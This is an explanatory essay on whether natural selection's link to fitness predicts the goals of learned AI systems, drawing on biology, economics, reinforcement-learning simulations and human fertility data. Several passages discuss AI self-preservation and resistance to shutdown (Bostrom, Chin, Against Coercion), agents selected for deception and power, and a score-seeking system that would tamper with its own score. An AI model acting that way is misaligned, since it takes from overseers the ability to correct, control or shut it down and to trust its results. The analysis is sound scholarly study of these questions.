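# Whether evolutionary fitness predicts the goals of designed or learned minds

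## Fitness, goals and the inference from one to the other

Under natural selection, heritable traits become more common when the organisms that carry them leave more descendants. This process produced the nervous systems of animals, and animals, with a few exceptions, behave in ways that keep them alive and reproducing. People readily infer that any mind capable enough to have goals will want to go on living and will compete for whatever it needs to do so. This inference now matters in practice because engineers build systems that plan and act, using methods other than breeding. Whether it holds for such systems depends on which features of selection made animals want to live.

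Human Progress' essay *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* rejects the expectation that digital agents will have the same arrangement of goals as evolved ones. It attributes this expectation to a narrow sample, since until recently the only goal-directed agents anyone knew were products of natural selection. The same assumption appears in the output of AI systems. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) compared language models trained in different ways. One, trained on human ratings, produced the sentence "Self-preservation is an important quality for any intelligent system to have." Another, trained to favour the good of humanity, produced a response disclaiming any interest in its own survival. Neither response is much evidence about intelligent systems in general, since both models had learned what to write from human text and their developers'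 training signals.

### The terms

The *reproductive fitness* of an organism, or of a heritable trait, is its expected contribution to later generations. In Darwin's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. A long-legged wolf that lightning kills before it breeds still had high fitness, because fitness depends on expected offspring. If fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually had, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents of Darwin's theory have long made that charge.

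Selection of this kind needs individuals that differ, differences that affect survival and reproduction, and offspring that resemble their parents. None of these conditions requires a biological organism, which is why some writers apply it to software too.

*Inclusive fitness* also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines it as personal fitness plus the sum of those effects, each multiplied by a coefficient *r*, the probability that the two animals share a given gene by descent. The value of *r* is one half for full siblings and one eighth for full cousins. A sterile worker ant has a personal fitness of zero, but she can have a high inclusive fitness by feeding the queen's brood. The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours such a sacrifice.

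A *goal* is an outcome that a mind represents and chooses actions to bring about. A woman walking to the shop for milk has a goal. A bacterium swimming toward oxygen acts as if it had one, but presumably it neither represents oxygen nor wants it. A mind wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filling out a tax return, which nobody has a drive to do but which averts trouble that would interfere with most other things people want. Survival can be either kind of goal. Humans often seem to value staying alive for its own sake. Bostrom argues that an artificial agent might not value its existence in this way and still have reason to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions, because it can help to bring about a final goal that lies in the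 future.

*Reward* is a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. If a system writes code that passes eight out of ten tests, the process might assign a reward of 0.8. Training on this number changes the system's behaviour whether or not the system has any concept of it.

### Evolved, designed and learned minds

An evolved mind gets its dispositions from selection among its ancestors. Even an evolved alien would probably have some familiar ones. Bostrom would not be surprised if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. He contrasts it with an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and which cares about none of those things.

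That sand-counter is a designed mind whose goal a programmer wrote in. Real designed systems are simpler. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate because its author programmed it to, and, as Human Progress points out, no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is one move from winning. The program represents the board and the legal moves, but not the computer or the plug.

Today's large language models are learned minds. Their developers write the training procedure and choose the data and scoring, and the training produces the behaviour. Human Progress treats such systems as designed when it recommends that "the goals we encode" in AI systems should hold only while the system is running, with a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown. If developers wrote the goal directly into the program, that might settle what its goal is. In a learned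 system, the clause changes which behaviour the training strengthens, and the developers still have to find out what goals the system acquires as a result.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, of which a modern language model has billions. Developers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. In the first phase of training a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next in a piece of human text. The training program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *w* is the weights, *L* is the loss and η is the step size. After enough repetitions,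 the network writes fluent prose. Evolution works through random variations across a population, whereas gradient descent changes a single network in a computed direction. The update rule does not require the network to represent the loss or to have the goal of lowering it.

Predicting human text is a form of imitation, but reinforcement learning needs no human answer to copy. The system tries something, a scoring procedure assigns a reward, and an update makes that behaviour more or less likely, usually by gradient descent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this as training an AI to maximise its expectation of discounted future rewards, that is, the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes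 how this process affects circuits within a network. If a circuit makes grabbing more likely when trash is in view, and grabbing brings high reward, training gives that circuit more influence over behaviour. Circuits that lead to poorly rewarded actions lose influence. The word "maximise" in the definition describes the training process, and the finished system may want reward, want the floor clean, or have only a reflex triggered by the sight of trash.

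### Three claims that people run together

"Selection made this mind, so it wants fitness" can mean three quite different things.

A mind that literally has fitness as its goal represents its own fitness and chooses actions to increase it. A man who organised his life around donating sperm to as many clinics as possible might qualify, but most people would find him odd, which suggests that the literal claim fits humans poorly. The AI equivalent is a *fitness-seeker*, a system that wants to be selected or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as a high reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses the dangers such systems would pose and describes itself as speculation about the future.

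A weaker claim is that the mind wants *proxy goals*, things that correlated with fitness where selection took place. People want sweet food, safety, sex, friends and status. Their ancestors who wanted these things tended to leave more descendants, but people can want them without any thought of descendants. Evolutionary psychologists therefore call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. The learned counterpart would be a coding system that wants its tests to pass but doesn't care about the score it earns when they do.

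An even weaker claim is that the mind merely acts as if it wanted fitness. Biologists can predict much of what ants do by treating each one as though it were maximising its inclusive fitness, without believing that ants have any concept of fitness. Some writing on AI uses the word "motivation" in the same weak sense. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a way of modelling inputs and outputs, without assuming that any part of the network resembles a desire.

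An argument goes wrong when it uses evidence for the as-if claim to support a conclusion that needs one of the other claims. *There is only one goal or drive*, a forum post, argues that self-perpetuation is the real goal behind all others and that goals are to some extent illusions that come from biological evolution. But if goals are illusions, then "self-perpetuation" only describes what surviving lineages did, which gives no grounds for saying what a new mind with a different history would choose.

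An observer who sees only the training may be unable to tell the three motivations apart. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* keeps motivations distinct because identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes. For example, three coding systems might pass every test during training, though one wants a high score, one wants working code, and one has a large stock of habits. If each could then alter the score directly, the system that wants a high score would have a reason to do so, unlike the one that wants working code. What the third did would depend on whether any of its habits happened to fit the new situation.

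### The inference in four steps

The argument that a mind will want to live because of evolutionary fitness requires all four of these premises: a selection process acts on the mind, the process acts on a known unit, it produces goals that favour that unit, and those goals persist when conditions change.

Some minds have no history of selection. A hand-written program that computes digits of pi, for example, has no ancestors that out-reproduced their rivals. Writers disagree about whether the AI industry amounts to natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour agents that deceive and gain power. Human Progress instead compares the process to the domestication of animals, in which breeders select for obedience.

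Even if the inference from fitness to goals fails, there is a second argument for expecting selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine* distinguishes arguments that appeal to natural selection from those that appeal to the instrumental value of staying in operation. The instrumental argument doesn't depend on evolutionary history. Chin (2026) uses it in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, where he attributes the self-preserving behaviour of some AI agents in experiments to the pursuit of assigned goals rather than a survival instinct. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Bostrom did and claims that an artificial system with long-term goals must keep track of its own continuity, and so has a functional analogue of self-preservation. "Must" is too strong, because an agent can have a long-term goal that someone else will carry out, or one that its own absence would serve. With or without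 that stronger claim, the instrumental argument depends on the content of the agent's goal and not on fitness.

The claim that an AI system will want to preserve itself has no definite content until someone specifies the unit of selection, the thing whose copies become more or less common. The unit need not be the organism, since some genes spread even though they do nothing for the reproduction of the animals that carry them. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha makes "unity of purpose" a precondition for treating a biological entity as an agent, and finds it far more readily in organisms than in genes or groups. For AI systems, the unit could be the patterns that reinforcement learning strengthens inside one set of weights, the whole set, which a company keeps or retires, or a product line, which customers reward. None is the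 obvious choice. A product line might do best if each model in it were easy to replace, in which case selection would favour models that do not resist their own retirement. Bostrom observes that software agents able to duplicate themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular implementation.

Knowing the unit of selection is not enough to infer a mind's goals, because selection responds to the effects of behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same effects. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of parental care, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Parents who really care about their children may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to. Selection among genes would then have produced a sincerely unselfish desire, so evidence that selection acted on genes does not show that the resulting mind is selfish.

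Persistence can fail in two ways. A goal may stay the same while its connection with fitness breaks. An essay on Read the Sequences gives the example of the taste for sweet and fatty food, which suited people who were often near starvation, but people now live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising. The goal itself may also change, as when a person gives up a goal after thinking hard about what matters, or when developers train a model further. The behavioural selection model explains little about changes of the second kind; *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motivations.

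### Why self-destruction is the hard test

An animal that causes its own death seems to be the clearest failure of the prediction. A taste for chocolate lowers fitness only by degrees, if at all, whereas death before reproduction ends any chance of offspring. Human Progress treats the honeybee's fatal sting and the male praying mantis that the female eats after mating as well-understood exceptions, and it also counts people whom a cult leader pushes to suicide as exceptions. It dismisses these cases a little too quickly, because what such a death shows about minds in general depends on how it came about.

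A honeybee worker seldom reproduces, and the sting that kills her can protect a nest full of relatives. If that explains why she stings, then selection on genes predicts her death, and the mistake was to treat the individual bee as the unit of selection. Her case supports prediction from fitness but refutes the idea that whatever evolves will want to live.

Pathology, meaning behaviour that results when a mechanism fails to do what selection or a designer shaped it to do, would have almost the opposite implication. A failing heart is not evidence that hearts are for something other than pumping. If human suicide is entirely pathological, it barely weakens the prediction that evolved minds want to live, and we should not expect a machine built quite differently to fail in the same way.

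Some people who end their lives may be making a rational choice, based on stable preferences and beliefs, that would have been different if the payoffs had been different. In that case, survival would be one goal among several, and other goals could outweigh it even in a mind produced by natural selection. Distinguishing this explanation from others requires knowing who gains from the death, whether some mechanism has broken down, and whether the behaviour responds to changes in what the agent stands to gain or lose.

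Much of this applies to *self-termination*, in which an artificial agent causes its own end. ("Suicide" is better kept for humans because the word suggests human motives.) A clean-up program whose last instruction is to delete itself finishes its job by doing so. The program has not malfunctioned, and it had no wish to live.

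## How natural selection produces desires

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides introduced the description of organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped the ancestors who had it to reproduce. For example, a taste bud responds to certain molecules in food and activates circuits that make the animal more inclined to eat similar food again. Animals have taste buds because ancestors with taste buds left more descendants, but nothing in the tongue or those circuits measures how many descendants the animal leaves.

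Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the idea in his Read the Sequences essay about sweet and fatty food. He compares an adaptation to a screwdriver, which someone designed for a purpose but which does not change shape to fit a different screw. If taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers dull, but they generally don't. Some appetites do adjust to what the body lacks. For example, rats that are short of sodium seek out salt. But this appetite is itself an adaptation to a shortage that rats' ancestors met repeatedly, and it doesn't protect rats against shortages their ancestors never met.

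Critics reply that the slogan confuses *how* an organism behaves with *why*. The chess computer Deep Blue only executed instructions, but that was how it pursued good positions, and it is still natural to describe it as trying to win. Likewise, executing adaptations could be how an animal maximises its expected fitness, given what it can detect. An animal that does badly in an unfamiliar environment would then be a maximiser with mistaken expectations, much like a chess program that loses because it cannot look far enough ahead.

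The critics are right that the two descriptions are compatible, but the comparison with chess is weaker than it looks. Deep Blue chose its moves by scoring the positions it examined, so an estimate of its chances of winning was part of the computation. An animal weighs hunger against fear, but its brain need not represent how many descendants it will have. If hunger counted as the animal's estimate of fitness, then any behaviour at all would count as maximising fitness under some mistaken estimate, and the description would rule nothing out.

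### When biologists can treat an organism as a maximiser

In a more careful version of the "why" explanation, biologists ask what an organism would do if it were choosing the strategy with the highest fitness. This often predicts its behaviour well. The biologist Alan Grafen set out to show when this reasoning is legitimate by connecting the equation for how gene frequencies change to an optimisation problem in which an individual picks the best strategy from a set.

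In the equation, the expected change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the gene and relative fitness. If carriers tend to do better than average, the gene spreads. If every individual already follows the best available strategy, no gene has an expected advantage, and no new variant from the same set of strategies could spread. Grafen also argued the converse, that if selection is producing no change and no possible variant could spread, every individual is behaving optimally. Treating organisms as maximisers is therefore justified when selection is no longer producing change and the variants needed for optimal behaviour could have arisen.

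Those conditions can fail. In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against the disease, but two copies cause a serious form of anaemia. When both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children will have two. Selection eventually stops changing the gene's frequency, yet many people still have much lower fitness than their neighbours with one copy. Other cases fail Samir Okasha's requirement of unity of purpose. Some genes end up in more than half of an animal's sperm while harming the animal, so the animal's traits do not all serve one purpose.

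Even where the conditions hold, Grafen's result concerns the strategy an organism follows and does not settle its motive, as Sober's example of parental care suggests. Animals can therefore be accurately described as maximising fitness without this giving any reason to expect them to want descendants. If anything, it makes the absence of that desire puzzling, because the simplest design would seem to be a creature that wanted descendants and worked out everything else.

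### Why not just want descendants?

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) explains the puzzle by what the creature doesn't know. Economists use *utility* for a number that represents how much an agent values something, and they assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Robson (2001) defines rationality as the extent to which an individual maximises utility while using all available information. This definition allows a perfectly rational creature to value anything, so the question is which values would leave it with the most descendants.

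Samuelson and Swinkels model an animal's life as a single decision to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food it has found. The animal survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The best rule is to accept whenever Δ = *p* − *q* is positive.

The animal cannot observe *p* and *q* directly. It gets a signal about each and converts both signals into estimates using the same rule. The difference between its estimates is δ. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it may also attach a utility *y* to the act of eating itself. It eats whenever *y* + δ is greater than zero. If *y* is zero, it eats only because it believes eating will help it reproduce, but if *y* is positive, it also likes food.

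The best value of *y* depends on the cases where the animal is undecided, which are those with δ = −*y*. If eating is on average the better choice in these cases, an animal with a slightly stronger liking for food will succeed more often. If eating is on average the worse choice, a weaker liking will do better. Under the model's assumptions, selection has nothing left to improve when

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0,

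which means that eating and abstaining are equally good, on average, whenever the animal finds them equally attractive. An animal that interprets its signals correctly already satisfies this condition at *y* = 0. It can care about reproduction alone, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that with a full understanding of the world it would do strictly better than an animal that also cared about eating and sex.

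One example shows what happens when the animal's understanding is poor. Suppose the probability *p* that eating succeeds is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. Abstaining always succeeds with probability one third, but the animal doesn't know this, and its signal about abstaining is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the animal cares only about success, then in the cases where the two choices look equal to it, *p* averages one half. Eating is therefore better than abstaining by one sixth in those cases, and the animal is turning down food it ought to eat. A liking for food of strength *y* shifts the point of indecision, and at the new point the average advantage of eating is 1/6 − *y*/2, which is zero when *y* is one third.

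With these numbers, an animal that cares only about reproducing succeeds 50% of the time. With the best liking for food, it succeeds about 52.5% of the time. An animal that knew the true value of abstaining would succeed 55.6% of the time. The liking makes up for part of the animal's ignorance without adding to what it knows.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection gave animals desires, rather than just better beliefs, because changing a taste is much easier than installing knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the better taste however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. An animal that relied on beliefs instead would need to know about vitamin A and its effects on the body. It couldn't learn everything from its own life, since several generations of plenty may come before a famine. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite an estimate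 that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, with the chance depending on the partner's age, health and other features. People can desire sex without knowing those odds, and the desire persists when contraception has made them irrelevant. A neighbour's respect leads to surviving children even less directly, which is presumably why people want status for its own sake.

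Arthur Robson offers another reason, based on learning from experience. In his model, as Samuelson and Swinkels summarise it, individuals must discover which foods are most useful where they live, and someone who valued only descendants would have very few observations to learn from. A woman who judged two kinds of root by how many of her children survived would have perhaps half a dozen results, most of them too late to be useful. If she enjoys certain nutrients, she can learn something about the roots each time she eats them.

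### What the strength of a desire reveals

In the economists' model, the best utility corrects an error in the animal's judgement, so people don't necessarily want most strongly whatever contributed most to their ancestors' fitness. If the animal already understands where an action leads, and values the result, the action needs no utility of its own. For example, courtship may matter a great deal to reproduction, but Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need not enjoy it for its own sake if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it.

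The size of the correction also depends on how reliable the animal's information is. Suppose that when the animal estimates an action's advantage as δ, the true advantage is *a* + *b*δ on average, where *a* and *b* are positive. The best utility is then *a*/*b*, which grows as *b* shrinks and the estimate becomes a poorer guide to the truth. The paper's example is blinking. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds before the urge to blink becomes overwhelming. The urge leaves almost no room for judgement because judgement would hardly ever improve on it; it's hard to imagine anyone having trustworthy evidence that it would be wise to hold out longer.

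The same reasoning can explain desires that look irrational. An early human might have known a lot about the danger of a hunt, since the movements of game change and people notice, but little about the risk of famine next year, which matters when deciding whether to eat a steak already in hand. A single utility for steak cannot suit both decisions, because one high enough to make people eat the steak in hand would also send them on hunts they should avoid. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a creature can do better with a moderate liking for steak plus some discomfort at the sight of a steak it isn't eating. The discomfort makes it eat what is in front of it but doesn't send it out on a dangerous hunt. People who put the cashews back in the pantry before dinner may be trying to avoid this discomfort.

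People can even want things more than they will enjoy them. Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how satisfied their choices will make them. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that this overestimate may also solve a design problem. It can be useful for people's feelings to adjust to what they have already experienced, so that a person who has prospered soon finds prosperity ordinary. But someone who foresaw the adjustment might see little point in working to prosper. If the utility that guides the choice differs from the satisfaction that follows, the person makes the effort anyway.

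These models show which utilities would be best under stated assumptions, and it is easy to invent such explanations for almost any desire after the fact. Samuelson and Swinkels also concede that requiring animals to use one rule to interpret every signal is a simplification, and unrealistic if taken literally. But their central argument requires only that animals make systematic mistakes about what promotes their reproduction and that inherited tastes can vary, both of which seem hard to deny. A creature with far better knowledge of its world might need fewer such tastes, so the argument doesn't show that every evolved mind must want food or sex for its own sake.

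### The best reward for a limited learner

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto set out a general framework in which a learner tries to accumulate reward over its lifetime, while a designer or natural selection separately scores the whole life for fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asking what an animal that can learn despite understanding its world poorly should find rewarding if the aim is to make it fit.

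The designer's problem is to choose the reward. Let *A* be a learner with all its limitations, *R* the set of reward functions it could have, and *P* the range of environments it might be born into, with a probability for each. Put the learner with reward function *r* into an environment *e*, and it lives through some history *h* of observations and actions. The fitness function *F* gives that history a score. The best reward function is

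*r*° = arg max over *r* in *R* of E[*F*(*h*)], where *e* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *e*⟩.

The best reward function in *R* is the one that gives the learner the highest fitness, averaged over its lives in different environments. *R* includes a reward that equals fitness, so by definition the best reward does at least as well as that one. The formula doesn't show whether it does noticeably better, so the researchers ran simulations to find out.

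In one of these, a bird lives on a grid of three rows and three columns, where walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that square. When the bird eats the worm, its fitness goes up by one and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird builds a statistical model of its surroundings from experience and always takes the best action according to that model. But its planning is flawed because it treats its current observation as all the information it needs, so it ignores the fact that it has just emptied a corridor.

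Singh and colleagues first rewarded the bird only for eating. It ate an average of 1.086 worms over a life of 10,000 steps, across 200 simulated environments. After finding food at the end of a corridor, it kept expecting food there and typically got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.51 worms. With the best reward the researchers found, the bird ate 408.70. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to having just eaten and 0.989 to novelty, which they measured as 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This kept the bird searching the corridors systematically, but it still needed some reward for eating, since otherwise it would have walked past the worms.

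Tooby and Cosmides argued that a goal such as having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The bird that cares only about eating shows that one can build something close to it, at least in a toy world. The bird had the right goal, but that goal gave it almost no guidance about where to look for food. If it could have remembered which corridors it had emptied and planned accordingly, the reward for novelty might have been a waste of time.

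In another of their simulations, a creature's life is too short for it to learn the best behaviour. It lives on a larger grid with two boxes that can hold food, and after opening a box it must eat at the very next step or the food escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first half of its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one penalised hunger slightly less when the creature had just opened a box. The creature therefore played with empty boxes, and when the food arrived it already knew what to do. Other reward functions made it open boxes so often that it neglected to eat.

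Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a simple reward for fitness would have been good enough given unlimited time, a stable environment and a learning method that reaches the best policy. But selection acts on an organism's whole life, including the time before it has learned to act well. The researchers also chose which features the rewards could use, and they included novelty because they expected it to help. The simulations therefore show that a reward unlike fitness can beat a reward for fitness by a very large margin, but they do not show which rewards evolution would find.

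Some evidence suggests that real animals have rewards of this sort. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces rather than eating, and in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals seem to inherit this curiosity. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory would have said they learn it because exploring has previously led to food or relief. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. Rewards that animals learn to associate with food also lose their power unless food keeps following, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without it.

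### Goals that evolve while actions are learned

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards themselves. In an older simulation, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) left the search to a population of creatures that lived, bred and died. The researchers wanted to know whether learning could occur when natural selection supplied the only feedback. Their creatures shared a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in, and were never told which was which.

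Each creature had two small neural networks. An action network turned what the creature sensed into a movement. The creature inherited this network's starting weights, which then changed as it learned. An evaluation network turned the same senses into a single number for how good the present situation was. The creature inherited this network too, but its weights stayed fixed for life, so it served as a set of inborn goals. If the evaluation rose from one step to the next, learning made the last action more likely in similar circumstances, and if it fell, less likely.

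A creature could inherit a bad evaluation network. If the network's output rose near carnivores, the creature would learn to approach them and would probably have few offspring. If the output rose near plants, the creature would learn to approach plants, and its offspring would inherit the same inclination to learn, but not what it had learned. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* stresses that this distinguishes the process from Lamarck's theory that parents pass on acquired characteristics.

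Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with evolution and learning together than with either alone. They published few of the details needed to repeat the work, and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of creature. They measured how long each population survived, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

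| Creatures with neural networks | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Combining evolution and learning worked best again, though its lead over learning alone was only about 6%. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. That probably reflects the short trials more than evolution in general, since selection has little time to improve a population that lasts under a thousand steps. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, the combination again beat learning alone, by 1,277.1 steps to 1,149.1.

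Their paper also uses the as-if description when it sets up the problem, stating that each creature's objective is to maximise its expected survival time. But the rule by which a creature learns doesn't include survival time, only the change in the creature's own evaluation. Learning from that change will promote survival if the creature inherited a suitable evaluation network, but may otherwise lead it to a carnivore.

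A creature that has to learn that carnivores are dangerous may be killed before it learns this. Selection can therefore favour creatures whose action networks start with the right response, so that behaviour their ancestors had to learn gradually becomes innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It can also weaken selection on inherited goals. A creature that flees carnivores from birth gains little from an evaluation network that rates them as bad. A mutation that made the network rate them as good would have badly harmed its ancestors, but it would do this creature much less harm, because the creature would seldom stay near a carnivore long enough to learn to approach it. Over many generations such mutations could accumulate, and the population's goals would drift away from what served its fitness even though it still behaved sensibly.

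The drift would have limits because the action network never stops learning. A sufficiently bad evaluation could slowly undo good innate behaviour, and selection would then act against it. A change in the environment could also reveal the drift, since creatures that had to relearn would learn from corrupted goals. Until then, an observer could not infer the goals from the behaviour. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, similarly notes that real creatures' goals arise from within and change with their surroundings, which makes it hard to identify the rewards that drive them.

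A biologist would therefore need to know more than a species' fitness to deduce its desires. In the formula of Singh and colleagues, the best reward depends on the fitness function *F*, but also on the environments *P*, the learner *A* and the rewards *R* that its nervous system can represent. The economists' *y* depends on similar facts, because the mistakes it corrects come from a particular way of interpreting a particular world. Someone who knew only that worms counted as fitness would have predicted that the bird should love worms, and would have missed the taste for novelty that contributed most to its success. And since the desires suit the world in which selection took place, a biologist who knew them perfectly still could not tell whether they promote fitness in a different one.

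## How closely human goals follow fitness

Natural selection produced humans, the only animals known to reason about almost anything, including their own fitness. Within a few centuries, they have moved into a world of cheap food, long schooling and contraceptive pills, very unlike the one in which selection shaped their desires. If fitness predicted what capable minds want, being able to feed and protect more children would presumably lead people to have more than their ancestors did.

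People are having far fewer children than they did in 1950. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at the current birth rates for each age. In *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimates that the world's rate fell from 4.84 in 1950 to 2.23 in 2021 and forecasts 1.59 for 2100. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a similar current figure of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

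A population needs a fertility rate of a little over two children per woman to stay the same size in the long run. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who put the global replacement level at about 2.20. They calculate from the latest birth registrations that fertility in 2026 is no higher than 2.19. They acknowledge that the gap is small enough to be a measurement error, but every recent revision has been in the same direction.

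People in rich countries generally have fewer children than people in poor ones. The institute's 2021 fertility rates are 1.51 births per woman in high-income countries and 4.29 in sub-Saharan Africa, and South Korea's rate fell from 5.72 to 0.82 as it grew rich. But wealth explains less of the variation than it once seemed to. Thailand's rate was 0.87 in 2025 and Colombia's was 1.01, both well below the institute's 2021 estimate of 1.64 for the United States. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the decline has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life has made it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

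*Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* followed Finns born between 1752 and 1879, before modern contraception. Among those who married and lived to 45, between 5.7% and 8.1% had no children, depending on sex and land ownership, and the rest had about six on average. Finland's fertility rate was 1.44 in 2021, and *Evidence from Finland and Sweden* reports that 22% of women and 32% of men were childless at age 40. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, since the older figures leave out people who never married, and many of the children would have died young. Childlessness is even more common in parts of East Asia. Of women born in 1975, 28% in Japan and 35% in Hong Kong never had a child.

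### Status, income and sperm banks

People work hard for status, and one evolutionary explanation is that status used to bring more surviving children. In some small societies it still does. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* studied a people in Bolivia who live largely by foraging and farming. Men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men their age, as did men respected for their skill or character. Fewer of the respected men's children died.

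The link between wealth and number of children often weakens or reverses once people depend on markets. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that wealthier people in small-scale societies often have more children, whereas many studies, especially of market economies, have found no association or a negative one. In *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015) studied 22 rural Polish communities partway through this change. They found that wealth and status generally had opposite effects on the number of children, though the pattern varied by community.

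Among men, at least, some of the old link between status and having children has survived industrialisation. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that Japanese men born between 1971 and 1975 were more likely to have children, and more likely to have three or more, with each step up in income. Among Japanese women of the same age, those in regular employment were the least likely to have children. Chudnovskaya (2019), in *Trends in Childlessness Among Highly Educated Men in Sweden*, found that higher earners were more likely to become fathers but that men with more prestigious degrees were not. One in four of the highly educated men she studied was childless at 45. These correlations could arise because women prefer men with money or because men who want a family look for better-paid work. They don't show that men pursue money to have descendants.

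Sperm donation is a cleaner test because it separates having descendants from nearly everything else that comes with a family. A donor can have many genetic children without raising any. Sperm banks advertise for donors and pay them. If men wanted descendants above all, they would pay the banks to accept them, and the banks would have long waiting lists. This is partly because banks reject many applicants and many countries limit how many families one donor can help. But men who valued descendants most would lobby hard against those limits, and there is little sign of that. A few men are exceptions and have fathered hundreds of children through donation.

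### Selection continues

Selection can continue when fertility is low because family sizes can still differ widely. For example, a third of women in a population may have no children while others have three or four. Twin studies have generally found that genes account for some of this variation, though upbringing and circumstances also matter a great deal.

The process could be quick on an evolutionary timescale. Suppose that people with an inherited fondness for children have two on average and everyone else has 1.5. If half the population started with this fondness and children always took after their parents, nearly 90% would have it after seven generations, or about two centuries. Real children resemble their parents much less closely, so the change would be slower.

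Differences in fertility between countries are a poor guide to where this will lead. A commenter on an essay by Jacob Cannell, discussed below, predicted that high-fertility populations would "inherit the world" and gave Muslim countries as one example. But Iran's fertility rate was 1.35 in 2025, and Tunisia's was 1.45 in 2024. Another commenter replied that selection among such groups acts mostly on their cultures, which outsiders can influence, and the speed at which fertility fell in these countries supports that reply. Selection may eventually produce people who want more children, but social change can alter family size much faster.

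### What people want for its own sake

The AI researcher Nate Soares wrote *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* after readers disputed the claim in its title. He asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a faculty that finds safe, well-stocked places to live by reasoning, and does so better than the enjoyment did. The offer also adjusts their attractiveness so that they lose no potential mates by becoming indifferent to art. Soares would refuse this offer, although a fitness-maximiser would accept it.

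He then asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. Finally, he offers to kill the reader and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. A fitness-maximiser would gladly accept this offer.

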